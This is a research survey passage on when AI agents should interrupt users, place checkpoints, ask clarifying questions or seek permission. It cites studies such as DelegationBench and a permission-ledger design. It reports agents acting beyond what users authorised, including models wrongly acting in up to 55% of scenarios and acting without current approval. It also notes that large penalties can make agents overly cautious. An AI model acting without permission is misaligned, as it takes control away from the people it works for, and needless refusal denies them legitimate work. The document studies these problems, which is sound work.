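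Programmers' response rates varied widely with the event that triggered the help. They responded to 73.1% of interventions after a change to several lines and 66.7% of those after a program run. They ignored about half of those that came after they finished a block of code, many of which only acknowledged the code and asked whether they needed anything else. They responded to 69.2% of interventions after a comment in the code, but many interventions after a comment or a selection of code were false alarms that disrupted their work.

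These results fit an older finding, which *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) summarises, that interruptions are least disruptive at natural breaks in a task. But help offered at a break may still not be worth having. *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026) therefore separates timing from usefulness. An event, such as the end of a paragraph, prompts the system to check whether help might be relevant, and rules about the context then determine whether it offers any. LookOut similarly separated its timing model from its estimate of what the user wanted.

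The best moment to interrupt also depends on the user. *Pro²Assist* (2026) describes a system that uses a camera worn by the user to guide them through tasks with many steps, such as preparing food. In a study with 20 participants, one who already knew the task complained about having to wait for instructions on a short, simple step. This is only one person's remark, but it suggests that a delay that suits novices will be too long for experts.

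Simulated users don't seem to be a reliable way to find good moments to interrupt. *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce a week-long field study of when people accept conversation from a smart speaker, using language models to simulate the people. The simulated people were extremely willing to talk while asleep or washing and much less willing while resting or doing chores, which did not match the original study.

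### Calling the user back to check

In all of these studies, the user does the work and the system chooses when to interrupt. When an agent does the work, someone has to decide when the user should look at it. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem of placing checkpoints, the points in a multi-step task where the agent stops so the user can check its work.

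One study began with eight people using commercial agents, including Manus and ChatGPT Agent, for five tasks such as booking a trip or turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Participants checked every step of the first task and only the end result of the others. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, because by then the result could be far from what they had wanted. But one also said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

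When something went wrong, participants mostly followed the same sequence, which Zhou and colleagues call confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo. Participants compared the final screenshot with what they wanted. If it was wrong, they went back through the record from the beginning to find the first bad step, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while the agent redid the task from there. One common kind of error was a mismatch between the agent's log and the screenshot, such as when the log recorded a click on July 4 but the screenshot showed July 9. Of 40 trials, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction.

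Their mathematical model makes four assumptions:

- A result is clearly right or wrong.
- The user does not know the task well, and so searches for an error from the beginning.
- An error spoils the steps after it.
- Once the user has approved a step, everything before it is right.

The eight participants did not always fit these assumptions. In two hotel bookings, they passed over an error partly because it was unclear what counted as one. For example, the agent sometimes chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport, which one person might call a mistake and another a good choice. In three trials with the cooking game Overcooked, they saw that the result was wrong but could not find the first error, because they had expected the agent to recover from it. Two experienced players skipped the step-by-step search and went straight to the important moments.

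### The expected time of a schedule

Suppose the user has approved everything up to step i of an N-step task, and the next checkpoint comes after step j. T[i,j] is the expected time from there until the whole task is finished and correct:

T[i,j] = C(j) + P(i,j) × V(j) + Σ F(m) × [D(i+1…m) + K(m) + R(m…j) + V(m−1)]

C(j) is the time the user needs to confirm the work at step j. P(i,j) is the probability that every step since i succeeded, which is the product of those steps' success probabilities. V(j) is the expected time from step j onwards if the later checkpoints are in the best places.

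The sum covers every step m, from i + 1 to j, that could be the first to go wrong. F(m) is the probability that step m fails after all the steps before it succeeded. If step m fails, the user inspects steps i + 1 to m, which takes D, and explains the correction, which takes K. The agent redoes steps m to j, which takes R, and the process continues from step m − 1, the last one known to be right. The first run of each step does not appear because it takes the same time under any schedule. K does not affect the choice of schedule either, since the user has to correct each error no matter when they find it.

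Zhou and colleagues solve this backwards. The last step always has a checkpoint, so the algorithm starts there, finds the best checkpoint placement from step N − 1 onward, then from step N − 2, and so on to the beginning. For a 16-step task, it needs 136 values of T rather than having to compare all 32,768 possible placements. If the agent changes its plan after a correction, the algorithm can run again on the remaining steps.

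An illustrative two-step task shows the trade-off. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8, and confirming, inspecting and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Correction time is left out. Once the user has approved the first step, checking the second takes one unit. With probability 0.2 the second step is wrong, so inspecting and redoing it add two units, and it must then be checked again. The expected remaining time V(1) therefore satisfies V(1) = 1 + 0.2 × (2 + V(1)), which gives V(1) = 1.75.

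Suppose a task has two steps, each succeeds with probability 0.8, and each check, inspection and redone step takes one unit of time. Let T be the expected time spent on checking and repair. If the user checks after each step, T = 1 + 0.8 × 1.75 + 0.2 × (2 + T), or 3.5, where 1.75 is the expected time to check and repair a single step. Now suppose the user checks only at the end. With probability 0.2 the first step fails, so the user inspects one step, the agent redoes both, and the process starts again. With probability 0.16 only the second step fails, so the user inspects both steps, the agent redoes one, and 1.75 remains. This gives T = 1 + 0.2 × (3 + T) + 0.16 × 4.75, or 2.95, so one check at the end is better. If each step succeeds only half the time, checking after each step is better, because it takes 8 units rather than 8.5. The two are equal at a success probability of about 0.62.

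These totals assume the user keeps to the same schedule after an error. The recursion instead switches to the best schedule, which lowers the worse total in each case, from 3.5 to 3.39 and from 8.5 to 8.25, but does not change which schedule is better. The recursion also counts an inspection after a one-step interval, although only one step could be wrong. Without that inspection, the totals at 0.8 are 3.0 for checking each step and 2.9 for one check, and the break-even point rises to about 0.78. The best schedule therefore depends a good deal on how quickly people find an error when they have few steps to search.

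### The experiment

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule on 48 people from a university community. Each person supervised simulated agents in three settings: online shopping (8 steps), image editing (12 steps) and Overcooked (16 steps). Everyone did each kind of task twice, once with the scheduled checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. The simulation fixed the agent's speed and mistakes, so the two versions differed only in when the user checked.

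Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with intermediate checkpoints, 13.54% less time than the 265 seconds with one check at the end. The reduction was 17% in shopping, 16% in Overcooked and 7% in image editing. Participants spent more time on confirmation in total, but 17% less on diagnosis and 22% less waiting for the agent to redo steps. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate checks and seven preferred one check at the end.

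The benefit of checkpoints depended on when the error occurred. They cut task time by about 29% when the agent went wrong early and about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but lengthened it by 4.5% when the error came late. Every trial in this comparison contained an error, and each participant's only error-free trial had no counterpart to compare it with. At the per-step success rates used in the model, between 87.5% and 93%, about a third of runs would have no error, and the extra checks would only add time to those runs. The average saving in real use could therefore be smaller than 13.54%.

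The experiment also did not compare the computed schedule with simpler ones, such as a check every four steps. In a separate simulation, Zhou and colleagues ran schedules with randomly placed checkpoints 5,000 times each. Schedules with very few or very many checks took longer, and the computed schedule did slightly better than the best random one, which had the same number of checks. Most of the gain seems to come from choosing roughly the right number of checkpoints rather than from placing them exactly.

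### How reliability changes the schedule

In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, Zhou and colleagues varied the success rate per step from 0.60 to 0.99. Up to 0.70, the best schedule had a checkpoint after nearly every step. The number of checkpoints fell quickly above 0.80, and at 0.99 only the one at the end remained. If some steps are less reliable, the checkpoints cluster around those steps.

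When errors are rare, the best gap between checks is roughly √(2c / (q × (d + r))) steps, where c is the time in seconds to confirm, d the time to inspect a step, r the time to redo one, and q the probability that a step goes wrong. With the simulation's values of 10 seconds for confirming, 3 for inspecting and 10 for redoing, the best gap is about 4 steps at a 9% error rate and about 12 at 1%. Cutting the error rate to a ninth therefore reduces how often the user checks only to about a third.

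Each check is also less likely to find an error. With a 9% error rate and 4 steps between checks, about 31% of checks find one, but with a 1% error rate and 12 steps between checks, only about 11% do. The model assumes that people notice every error at a checkpoint, which becomes less likely if approval fatigue sets in after a long run of checks that find nothing.

The success rates in the experiment came from tests of agents in 2024 and 2025. Newer models make fewer mistakes on tasks of the same length, which suggests that people should check those tasks less often. But users also give more reliable agents longer tasks, which would need intermediate checkpoints again. An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps finishes 16 steps without an error 85% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time.

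Users may want fewer checks than the agent's error rates call for. Many participants saw shopping as trivial and expected few checks, although real agents often failed at it. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting with cautious estimates of the agent's reliability on a new task and raising them as it succeeds, so that checks become rarer. One participant compared this to supervising a new employee, whose intermediate work they would want to see until they trusted the employee.

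The model also treats a second of waiting for the agent as equal to a second of checking its work. That suited the experiment, in which people sat and watched, spending 78% of their time waiting. Someone who can do other work while the agent runs loses much less time when it has to redo steps. Setting r to zero in the approximation raises the best gap between checks at a 1% error rate from about 12 steps to about 26. Each check would then also interrupt the other work, which widens the gap further. Many waits are too short for other work, however. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* suggests that showing people information during such a wait may disrupt them less than interrupting them at other times, since they have already stopped working.

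### Errors that cost more than time

In the model, the only harm from an error is the time it takes to find and repair it. Suppose that, in the two-step example, the first step fills in the recipients of an email and the second sends it. If the first step is wrong and nobody checks before the second, the email goes to the wrong people, and redoing the step cannot unsend it. Let L be this damage, measured in the time one check takes. Checking each step is better whenever L is greater than (p² + p − 1) / (1 − p), where p is the probability that a step succeeds.

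| Success per step (illustrative) | Time if the user checks each step | Time if the user checks once at the end | Damage above which checking each step is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8.0 | 8.5 | any |
| 0.80 | 3.5 | 2.95 | 2.2 |
| 0.90 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| 0.99 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 97 |

If a check takes ten seconds, 97 units is about 16 minutes. Sending a routine message for a colleague to the wrong person probably does less harm than losing 16 minutes, so at 99% reliability the check is not worth making. Sending a confidential file to a customer could easily do far more harm. Regular checkpoints become less useful as agents become more reliable, but a checkpoint before a damaging step can still be well worth making. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions require checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy.

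Even a compulsory checkpoint has to come at the right time. In their model, the user confirms a step after the agent has carried it out. A check after step one can catch a wrong recipient, but the agent attaches the file and sends the message in step two, so a check after that step is too late to stop it from sending the wrong file. To prevent that, the agent would have to show the user the finished message and ask for approval before sending it.

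A late check may also miss the error. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position: Knowing Isn't Understanding*, argue that an agent's early, decisive actions can change its surroundings and so remove the evidence of a misunderstanding. They offer no data for this, but the folder-tidying agent that mistakes two reports for the same document would be an example. Once it has deleted one, the folder looks tidy and the user can no longer compare the two.

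## Why an agent asks: missing facts, unclear goals or missing permission

Suppose the person who wants their downloads folder tidied also asks the agent to send Maria the budget. The folder holds two budgets, and the agent lacks a fact because it cannot tell which one Maria needs. The goal of tidying is also unclear, because nothing on the disk settles what this person counts as tidy, and they may not have decided. The agent then finds some duplicate installers. It has checked that they are identical, and the person has said they want them gone. The agent could delete them permanently with one command, but it lacks permission because the person has only allowed it to move files to the trash.

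An agent asks a clarification question when it lacks a fact or doesn't know what the person intends, as in "Which budget?" or "Do you want old files removed or only sorted?" It makes an approval request when the action is already clear but it needs permission, as in "May I delete these installers for good?"

An agent can sometimes avoid a clarification question. It might open both budgets and find Maria's comments in one of them, or choose an action that suits every likely meaning of "tidy", such as sorting files into subfolders. But only the person can give permission, however much the agent finds out. A carelessly worded question can confuse clarification with permission. If the agent asks "Shall I delete the screenshots?" and the person says no, the agent doesn't learn whether they want to keep the screenshots or delete them themselves.

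### The value of an answer

Horvitz's asking range covers a single question about a single goal. An agent that could ask several different questions needs a value for each. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, calculate it as follows:

Net value of a question = expected value of acting after the answer − value of acting now − cost of asking

The agent asks the question with the highest net value, and acts if no question has a positive one.

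Suppose the folder holds three budgets. The agent assigns probability 0.5 to Maria needing the March budget, 0.3 to February's and 0.2 to January's. Sending the right file is worth 1 and sending a wrong one is worth 0, so sending March now has an expected value of 0.5. If the agent asks "Is it March?", the answer is yes half the time. If the answer is no, February's probability rises to 0.6, and the agent sends that file. The expected value with the answer is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8, so the answer is worth 0.3. Asking "Is it January?" is worth only 0.2, because the agent would still send March after a "no". If asking a question subtracts 0.1, the agent should ask about March.

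The calculation covers only the next question, so it can lead the agent to a worse choice. Suppose the agent can ask only yes-or-no questions, and each one asked subtracts 0.31 from the result. Asking about March would subtract more than the answer would add, so the agent sends March without asking, for an expected value of 0.5. If it had planned to ask a second question after a "no", the expected value would have been 1 − 0.31 − 0.5 × 0.31, or about 0.535.

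Higher stakes make asking more worthwhile because they raise the value of acting correctly. If the right file were worth 10 instead of 1, every answer would be worth ten times as much, while the person's effort in replying would stay the same. An agent that asks whenever its confidence falls below a fixed level would treat both cases the same, because its confidence is 0.5 in each.

Dong and colleagues tested a method for deciding when an agent should stop asking yes-or-no questions in a guessing game. Identifying one of 100 animals was worth 1 point, and diagnosing one of 15 diseases from a patient's chat with a doctor was worth 10. They compared the method with alternatives such as a fixed number of questions or a confidence threshold, which they tuned separately for each size of deduction per question. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and a deduction of 0.05, the method scored 5.01 and the best alternative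 3.65. At 0.10, the method scored 1.38 and the best alternative 2.28. At 0.20, the method scored −0.96, when never asking would have scored 0. An agent that calculated correctly would have stopped asking at that deduction, so the model probably overestimated how much it would learn from the answers.

In some tasks, a program can calculate exactly how much a missing fact matters. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) describes a test in which an agent must produce a plan from a brief and some records, while an operator has the day's notes. A solver, a program that finds the best plan, calculates the regret that could result from not knowing each fact in the notes, meaning how far the agent's plan could fall short of the best one. The test also includes "twins", facts that leave the plan unchanged. For example, a broken van matters only if the delivery plan would have used it.

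### Unclear requests and hard tasks

An agent can estimate the probabilities in the budget example by having its language model state them directly, or by sampling several responses to the same request, as Derner did, and measuring how much they differ. The usual measure is entropy, which is zero when all the responses agree and grows as they spread out. *CLAIM* (2026) compares models trained on entropy alone, on a language model's judgement of the request alone, and on both. Neither signal was enough by itself, apparently because they pick up different kinds of ambiguity. For instance, a model that always makes the same hidden assumption will give consistent answers to a vague request, so entropy will be low.

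A single confidence figure also doesn't show why an agent is uncertain. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that try to identify the cause by distinguishing gaps in knowledge, limits of ability and ambiguity in the request. An agent that lacks knowledge can search for it, and one that lacks the ability can hand the task back. Asking the person helps most when the request is ambiguous.

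*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) builds a simple version of this split into the agent's instructions. At each step, the agent first rates the request's incompleteness as 0 if it has exactly one correct reading, 0.5 if it leaves open a choice on which the person probably has a preference, and 1 if critical details are missing. The agent then chooses an action and separately rates its confidence that the action will help. It must ask if the first rating is 0.5 or more. Low confidence in the action alone does not trigger a question.

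To test this, Matsnev removed details from about half of a set of shopping tasks and simulated household chores, leaving instructions such as "put a mug somewhere". He compared the split ratings with a single confidence rating on five language models, using 100 tasks for each combination. He scored them by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of incomplete requests that the agent asked about with the share of its questions that were warranted. Averaged over the models, splitting the ratings raised F1 from 0.39 to 0.68 on chores and from 0.18 to 0.46 on shopping.

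These scores are less impressive than the gains suggest, because an agent that asks every time has an F1 of about 0.67 if half the requests are incomplete. The split ratings therefore did about as well as constant asking on the chores and worse on shopping. Asking badly also lowered task completion. With split ratings, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp asked questions on about 93% of the incomplete chores, but about four in ten of its questions concerned requests that were already complete. It finished 23% of the tasks, compared with 54% when it gave a single rating.

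### Doubt about each part of an action

A tool call has named parts, called arguments. To send an email, the agent must supply a recipient, an attachment and a sending time. The agent can estimate how uncertain it is about each argument and use that to decide what to ask about.

Suppose the agent is 99% sure of the recipient, 60% sure of the attachment and 90% sure of the time, and these doubts are independent. The whole call is right with probability 0.99 × 0.6 × 0.9, or about 0.53. From that figure alone, the agent could tell that something may be wrong, but not which argument. If a correct email is worth 1 and an incorrect one 0, the value of asking about an argument is how much it raises the probability that the whole call is right. Now suppose sending the email to the wrong person would expose confidential figures and is worth −50.

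| Argument | Probability it is right (illustrative) | Value of asking, if any mistake is worth 0 | Value of asking, if a wrong recipient is worth −50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 0.99 | 0.005 | 0.51 |
| Attachment | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Time | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In the second case, the agent should ask first about the argument it is most certain of. If it instead chose the question that would most reduce its uncertainty, it would still ask about the attachment. The independence assumption may also fail, because the right budget to attach can depend on the recipient.

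Suri and colleagues built SAGE-Agent, a system that applies this kind of structured uncertainty to tool calls and uses it in training. Matsnev reports that the training raised a small model's accuracy in deciding when to clarify from 36.5% to 65.2%. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) describes another method for choosing questions before tool calls, which scores a question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the person's goal. According to the paper, models need such a score because they otherwise tend to ask safe, generic questions that yield little information.

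### One method, step by step

A person's goal may be harder to list than the arguments of an email. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues designed their assistant, REVOIR, for requests whose possible meanings have to be written out in ordinary language. For "tidy my downloads folder", it would work like this:

1. A language model writes down several things the person might mean, such as freeing disk space, sorting files by type or removing only duplicates.
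2. The model scores how well each meaning fits the conversation so far. The scores become weights.
3. The model drafts one or more possible actions and scores each against every meaning. The weighted average of the scores, minus any cost to the person, is the value of that action.
4. The model drafts several questions. For each, it picks a meaning according to the weights, simulates the person's answer, updates the weights and repeats step 3. The average result, minus the cost of the question and answer, is the value of asking.
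5. REVOIR asks the best question if that is worth more than the best action. Otherwise it acts.

The penalty for sending a message can depend on its length. In one test on ambiguous factual questions, there was no penalty up to a word limit, for example 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user. Beyond that limit, the penalty rose steadily, reaching 1 at twice the limit.

Another test of REVOIR used ADAPT, a benchmark in which an assistant prepares meals in a simulated kitchen with more than 230 objects. A user might ask for an omelette without mentioning a preference for non-dairy milk or for drinks served first. The score is the percentage of these unstated preferences that the finished meal satisfies. The main baseline, a model that the benchmark's creators had trained to ask useful questions, scored about 44%. REVOIR received no training. With other users' preferences as examples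 in its instructions, it scored 58.8% for users who appeared in those examples and 56.0% for new ones, and asked about a fifth as many questions as the baseline. Without examples it scored 51.5% and 49.5%, roughly level with an assistant that always asked, while asking an eleventh as many questions.

The penalty for asking was only 0.0005 in this test, on a scale where satisfying every preference was worth 1. The results therefore show that REVOIR can recognise questions that would not help, but give little evidence of how it weighs a useful answer against tiring the user. The always-asking assistant received far more answers but scored about six points below REVOIR with examples, so some of REVOIR's advantage must come from the examples or from how it used the answers. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also took the baseline scores from the original ADAPT paper instead of rerunning those systems.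 The users and their answers were simulated.

### Where the estimates fail

Language models tend to be overconfident. Matsnev found that GPT-5.1's stated confidence exceeded its success rate for every method on every set of tasks, with average gaps of 24 to 66 percentage points. He suggests that a model tends to justify an action it has already chosen. Stated confidence may still help to rank actions from safer to riskier, but it is not the calibrated probability that Horvitz's rule needs. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals and less so for diseases, where mistakes counted ten times as much.

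Longer reasoning does not seem to fix this. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5.4 mini in an agent that did not explicitly calculate a question's value. Above the low setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved little and unevenly. They think the model used the extra reasoning to compose a better answer to the original question as it already understood it.

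Even accurate probabilities cover only the possibilities the agent has thought of. Kaur and colleagues argue that an agent with an incomplete picture of the task can be well calibrated within that picture and still miss what matters. Suppose the agent tidying the folder considers three meanings of "tidy" and is rightly confident about which one the person intends. If it hasn't considered that the accounting program reads files from that folder, its estimates won't prompt a question about it. REVOIR would have the same problem in step 1, because a question's value can come only from meanings on the list. Someone could ask the agent to look for missing considerations, but there is no obvious way to assign a probability to the ones it doesn't find.

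### Permission as a hard limit

Once the agent knows how the person wants the folder tidied, it may still need permission. Tang and colleagues give an agent four modes at each moment: stay silent, ask, assist or act. Assisting means offering something the person can reject, such as a suggestion or a draft, while acting means using tools, spending resources or changing something outside the conversation. With the installers, the agent could say nothing for now, ask whether it may delete them, list what it would delete, or run the command.

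They give the value of one step as

Utility = task benefit + β × long-term benefit − λ₁ × interruption − λ₂ × effort of answering − λ₃ × errors and undoing them − λ₄ × lost privacy

The weights β and λ put the different effects on one scale. The long-term benefit must be one the user endorses, so an agent cannot count more frequent use of itself as a benefit. This is still Horvitz's approach with more terms.

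Before comparing utilities, the agent removes every action that the person has not permitted, so authorisation is not a term in the comparison. It checks permissions in what Tang and colleagues call a permission ledger, a record of which actions the person has authorised, on which objects, for what purpose and until when. Only verified consent, a verified change of scope or a verified withdrawal can alter the ledger. A person who has approved twenty similar deletions is more likely to approve the next one, but those approvals add nothing to the ledger unless the person also agreed to a standing rule.

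The agent also rules out actions whose probability of severe harm is above a set limit. If the limit is one in a thousand and the agent estimates a one in two hundred chance that a spreadsheet is the only copy of the accounts, it cannot delete the spreadsheet, even with permission. Unlike the permission filter, this filter relies on the agent's own estimates, so overconfidence can weaken it.

The permission filter can lead to a different choice from a pure expected-utility rule. Suppose the probability that the person would agree to the permanent deletion of the installers is 0.995. A wanted deletion has a utility of 1, an unwanted one −10 and doing nothing 0, and asking a question lowers utility by 0.1. Deleting at once has an expected utility of 0.995 − 0.05 = 0.945, and asking first has 0.995 − 0.1 = 0.895, so an agent following the expected-utility rule would delete without asking. Under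 the permission filter, deleting is not yet an option, so the agent compares asking only with doing nothing. It therefore asks, although this has an expected utility 0.05 lower than deleting at once.

A clarification question is worth asking only if the answer might change what the agent thinks is best. An approval request can be worth making even when the agent knows what is best and is almost certain the person will say yes, because it isn't allowed to act until they do. Better predictions of what people want will make clarification questions rarer, but the agent will still need approval unless the person gives permission in advance.

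Designers still have to decide which requirements to enforce as hard limits. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) describes a tool-selection system that treats access rights as a hard limit, so no predicted benefit can override a refusal. But if an agent has the right to edit a support ticket and closes it without current approval, the system treats this as an unsafe outcome and deducts 2 from a utility in which success is worth 1. Tang and colleagues' standard would rule out closing the ticket without that approval.

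### Whether a very large cost would do the same

An advocate of expected utility can reply that a hard limit is unnecessary. If acting without permission has a large enough cost, the agent will never choose it, and all its decisions can use one formula. *The Oversight Game* (2025) includes a proof of this for a model in which an agent can ask and a person can oversee it, each at some cost. The best policy is always safe if the penalty for a violation is greater than

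(cost of asking + cost of overseeing) / ((1 − γ) × η)

Here γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before it, and η is the smallest probability of a violation that any unsafe policy can have. If asking and overseeing each reduce the reward by 0.1 per step and γ is 0.99, a safe policy loses at most 0.2 / 0.01 = 20 in total. An unsafe policy loses at least η times the penalty, so if η is 0.01, a penalty above 2,000 is enough. If η is 0.0001, the penalty must exceed 200,000, and if unsafe policies can have violation probabilities arbitrarily close to zero, the proof gives no finite figure. An earlier paper on control systems, *Safe Value Functions* (2021), also proves that, under certain conditions, a finite penalty for failure is enough to make every optimal policy safe.

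Whether the reply works for permission depends on what the agent is penalized for. Suppose it is penalized only if the person objects. In the installer example, asking is then better than acting only if the loss from an unwanted deletion is more than 0.1 divided by the probability of an objection. That threshold is 20 at a probability of 0.005 and 1,000 at 0.0001. Whatever loss the designer chooses, an agent that is sure enough of the person's consent will skip the question, and models are often too sure.

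Now suppose the agent is penalized whenever it acts without recorded permission, whether or not the person minds. The agent can check the record, so it no longer has to divide by a small probability, and a penalty above 0.05 is enough to make it ask about the installers. A penalty larger than the greatest possible benefit of any action would work in every case, just as the hard limit does. The reply therefore succeeds if the possible benefits have a known maximum. If the agent estimates the benefits itself and can arrive at an enormous figure, the hard limit is safer.

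Large penalties can also cause problems when an agent learns by trial and error. *CSPO* (2026) explains that smooth penalties, such as the square of the amount by which an agent exceeds a limit, typically match a hard constraint exactly only as their weight grows without bound. Large weights make learning less stable and can leave an agent overly cautious. For example, if the penalty is 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the agent's permission doesn't cover a file, the expected loss is 10, so the agent won't delete the file when doing so is worth 1.

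A hard limit also has a drawback. If a faulty script is overwriting the person's photographs while they sleep, and the agent has no permission to stop programs, Tang and colleagues' rule forbids it to stop the script, however valuable the photographs are. The person could grant permission beforehand, but few people will foresee every emergency.

Applying the hard limit also requires deciding what a permission covers. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) presents a system that labels each tool call "allow", "ask" or "deny" according to the user's consent, and a test based on ways an agent could exceed that consent, such as opening files outside the agreed area, sending data to the wrong destination, or sending a message when the user only wanted a draft. In each case the agent may have permission for something close to what it does. A user who says "deal with Maria's email" may have authorised the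 agent to send a reply or only to draft one, and the agent has to work out which before it can check the ledger.

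## How well language models judge when to ask

In a long task, an agent must repeatedly judge whether the person's instruction covers the next action. Researchers usually test this judgement by showing a language model proposed actions, asking whether to go ahead, and counting how often its answers match those of human annotators. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) checked whether this score predicts what the model does as an agent.

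### The scenarios

Each of the benchmark's 156 scenarios gives the model an instruction, a little context and one proposed action, written as a tool call. For example, the user asks it to clean up generated files in a downloads folder, and the proposed action moves a thumbnail image to the trash. The model can choose to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse.

Ninety-six of the scenarios form 48 matched pairs, and the two scenarios in each pair differ in a single feature. Twelve pairs vary reversibility. In the other version of the downloads scenario, for example, the proposed action deletes the thumbnail permanently. Twelve pairs vary the stakes (how serious a mistake would be), twelve vary visibility (whether other people will see the result), and twelve vary scope (whether the user asked for the action). In one of the scope pairs, the same calendar edit follows either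 "Move Project Sync to 3 PM" or a request to look for conflicts in tomorrow's calendar and report back.

Ten models from five families each judged every scenario five times. A model's act rate for a scenario is the share of the five trials in which it chose to act. Three computer-science students also labelled every scenario independently, and at least two of them agreed on 149 scenarios.

### Agreement and a keyword rule

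The models chose the annotators' majority answer in 50.6% to 73.4% of scenarios. Always answering "act" would have scored 46.3%, and always asking for permission 47.7%. When two annotators agreed, the third agreed with them 74–80% of the time, so the best model came close to a person's score.

A simple rule agreed with the annotators in 69.1% of scenarios, more often than eight of the ten models. It asks for information if the text contains one of 15 phrases that suggest a missing fact, asks for permission if one of 14 risk words appears outside the instruction, and otherwise acts. Pochampally wrote the rule as a counterexample after seeing the benchmark, so it would probably do worse on new scenarios. Its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs, while the models' act rates moved in the expected direction in 22 to 34 pairs. A policy can therefore get a high agreement score while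 ignoring most of the features that ought to matter.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed most with the annotators, but its act rate changed in the fewest pairs of any model, and raising the stakes never changed it. Changing in more pairs is not always better, though. The annotators' own votes moved in the expected direction in only 20 pairs, fewer than any model's act rate did. This is partly because three votes are a coarse measure, and partly because the annotators rarely approved even the low-stakes actions, which left little room for higher stakes to change their answers.

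The models and annotators differed most over scope. When the user had not asked for the action, the models' act rates fell by 78 to 100 percentage points, while the annotators' votes for acting fell only from 81% to 53%. In 8 of the 12 pairs, most annotators still approved the action, such as moving the Project Sync meeting when the user had asked only for a report. If permission is a hard limit, as it is for Tang and colleagues, the models were right to hold back, even though doing so lowered their scores.

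The annotators are a weak standard for judging individual models because they agreed only modestly with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.54 on whether to act and 0.44 on which of the four answers to give. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with one annotator about 25 percentage points more often than with another, although the ranking of models was much the same whichever annotator served as the reference.

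Most of the models' errors were acting when the majority of annotators would have held back. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 55% of the scenarios where the majority would have held back, and held back in 19% of those where the majority would have acted. Nine of the ten models had a higher rate of wrongly acting than of wrongly holding back. The exception was Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which wrongly acted in 20% of the first group of scenarios and wrongly held back in 29% of the second.

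Under Horvitz's rule, the action threshold should rise when a mistake would be more harmful or harder to reverse. The models' act rates fell by 17 to 63 points when an action became irreversible and by up to 65 points when the stakes rose. Visibility to others made almost no difference for most models. These figures are uncertain because each feature's pairs come from only three families of similar scenarios. A later review also found that 13 of the 24 pairs for stakes and reversibility changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Without those pairs, the drop in act rate at higher stakes shrank from 42 points to 12 for GPT-5.6 Sol and grew from 65 to 100 for Claude Opus 4.8.

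### Different wording, different answers

To test how much the form of the question matters, Pochampally gave the models 48 of the scenarios in five formats. One was the original menu of four answers. Three others varied the order of the answers, described them more concisely, or presented them in the style of a policy. The fifth removed the menu and asked for a sentence or two of free text.

The overall act rate of GPT-OSS-20B changed by as much as 52.5 points between formats, equivalent to a different decision in about 25 of the 48 scenarios. Claude Opus 4.8 changed by no more than 4.2 points. Even closely related models differed, with GPT-5.6 Terra changing by up to 30 points and GPT-5.6 Luna by up to 8.3. The policy-style version caused the largest change for eight of the ten models. Models that gave the same answer on repeated trials tended to change less across formats.

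Varying the order of the answers is an easy partial remedy. It brought every model's answer frequencies closer to the annotators' votes, though only slightly for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But if how often a model chooses to act depends so heavily on the layout of the question, that frequency is still a poor substitute for the probability in the expected-utility rule. An action threshold tuned with one prompt could stop working after someone rewrites the prompt.

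### Judging an action and taking it

In a further test, the models had to carry out the same 48 tasks themselves, without seeing the proposed actions. They had 15 simulated tools and up to three turns, and could ask the user a question at any point. Every model asked for permission less often in this test than when it only judged the proposed actions.

| Model | Asked for permission when judging (%) | Asked for permission when doing the task (%) | Chose to act when judging (%) | Called the proposed tool when doing the task (%) |
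|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2 | 15.8 | 72.4 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17.5 | 12.5 | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.6 | 14.6 | 64.8 | 60.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15.8 | 4.6 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.0 | 0.4 | 68.8 | 77.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5 | 20.0 | 64.1 | 60.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.3 | 16.3 | 68.3 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0 | 6.7 | 61.4 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5 | 4.2 | 45.5 | 81.4 |
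| Qwen 3.6 27B | 23.4 | 5.7 | 62.6 | 84.0 |

The last two columns cover only the 29 scenarios in which a model could work out every argument of the tool call from the text. In these scenarios, asking less often did not always mean acting more often. Five of the models called the proposed tool less often than they had chosen to act in their written judgements, and Claude Opus 4.8 called it about as often. The others called it more often, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had the best agreement score, had the largest gap of any model between its judgements and its behaviour.

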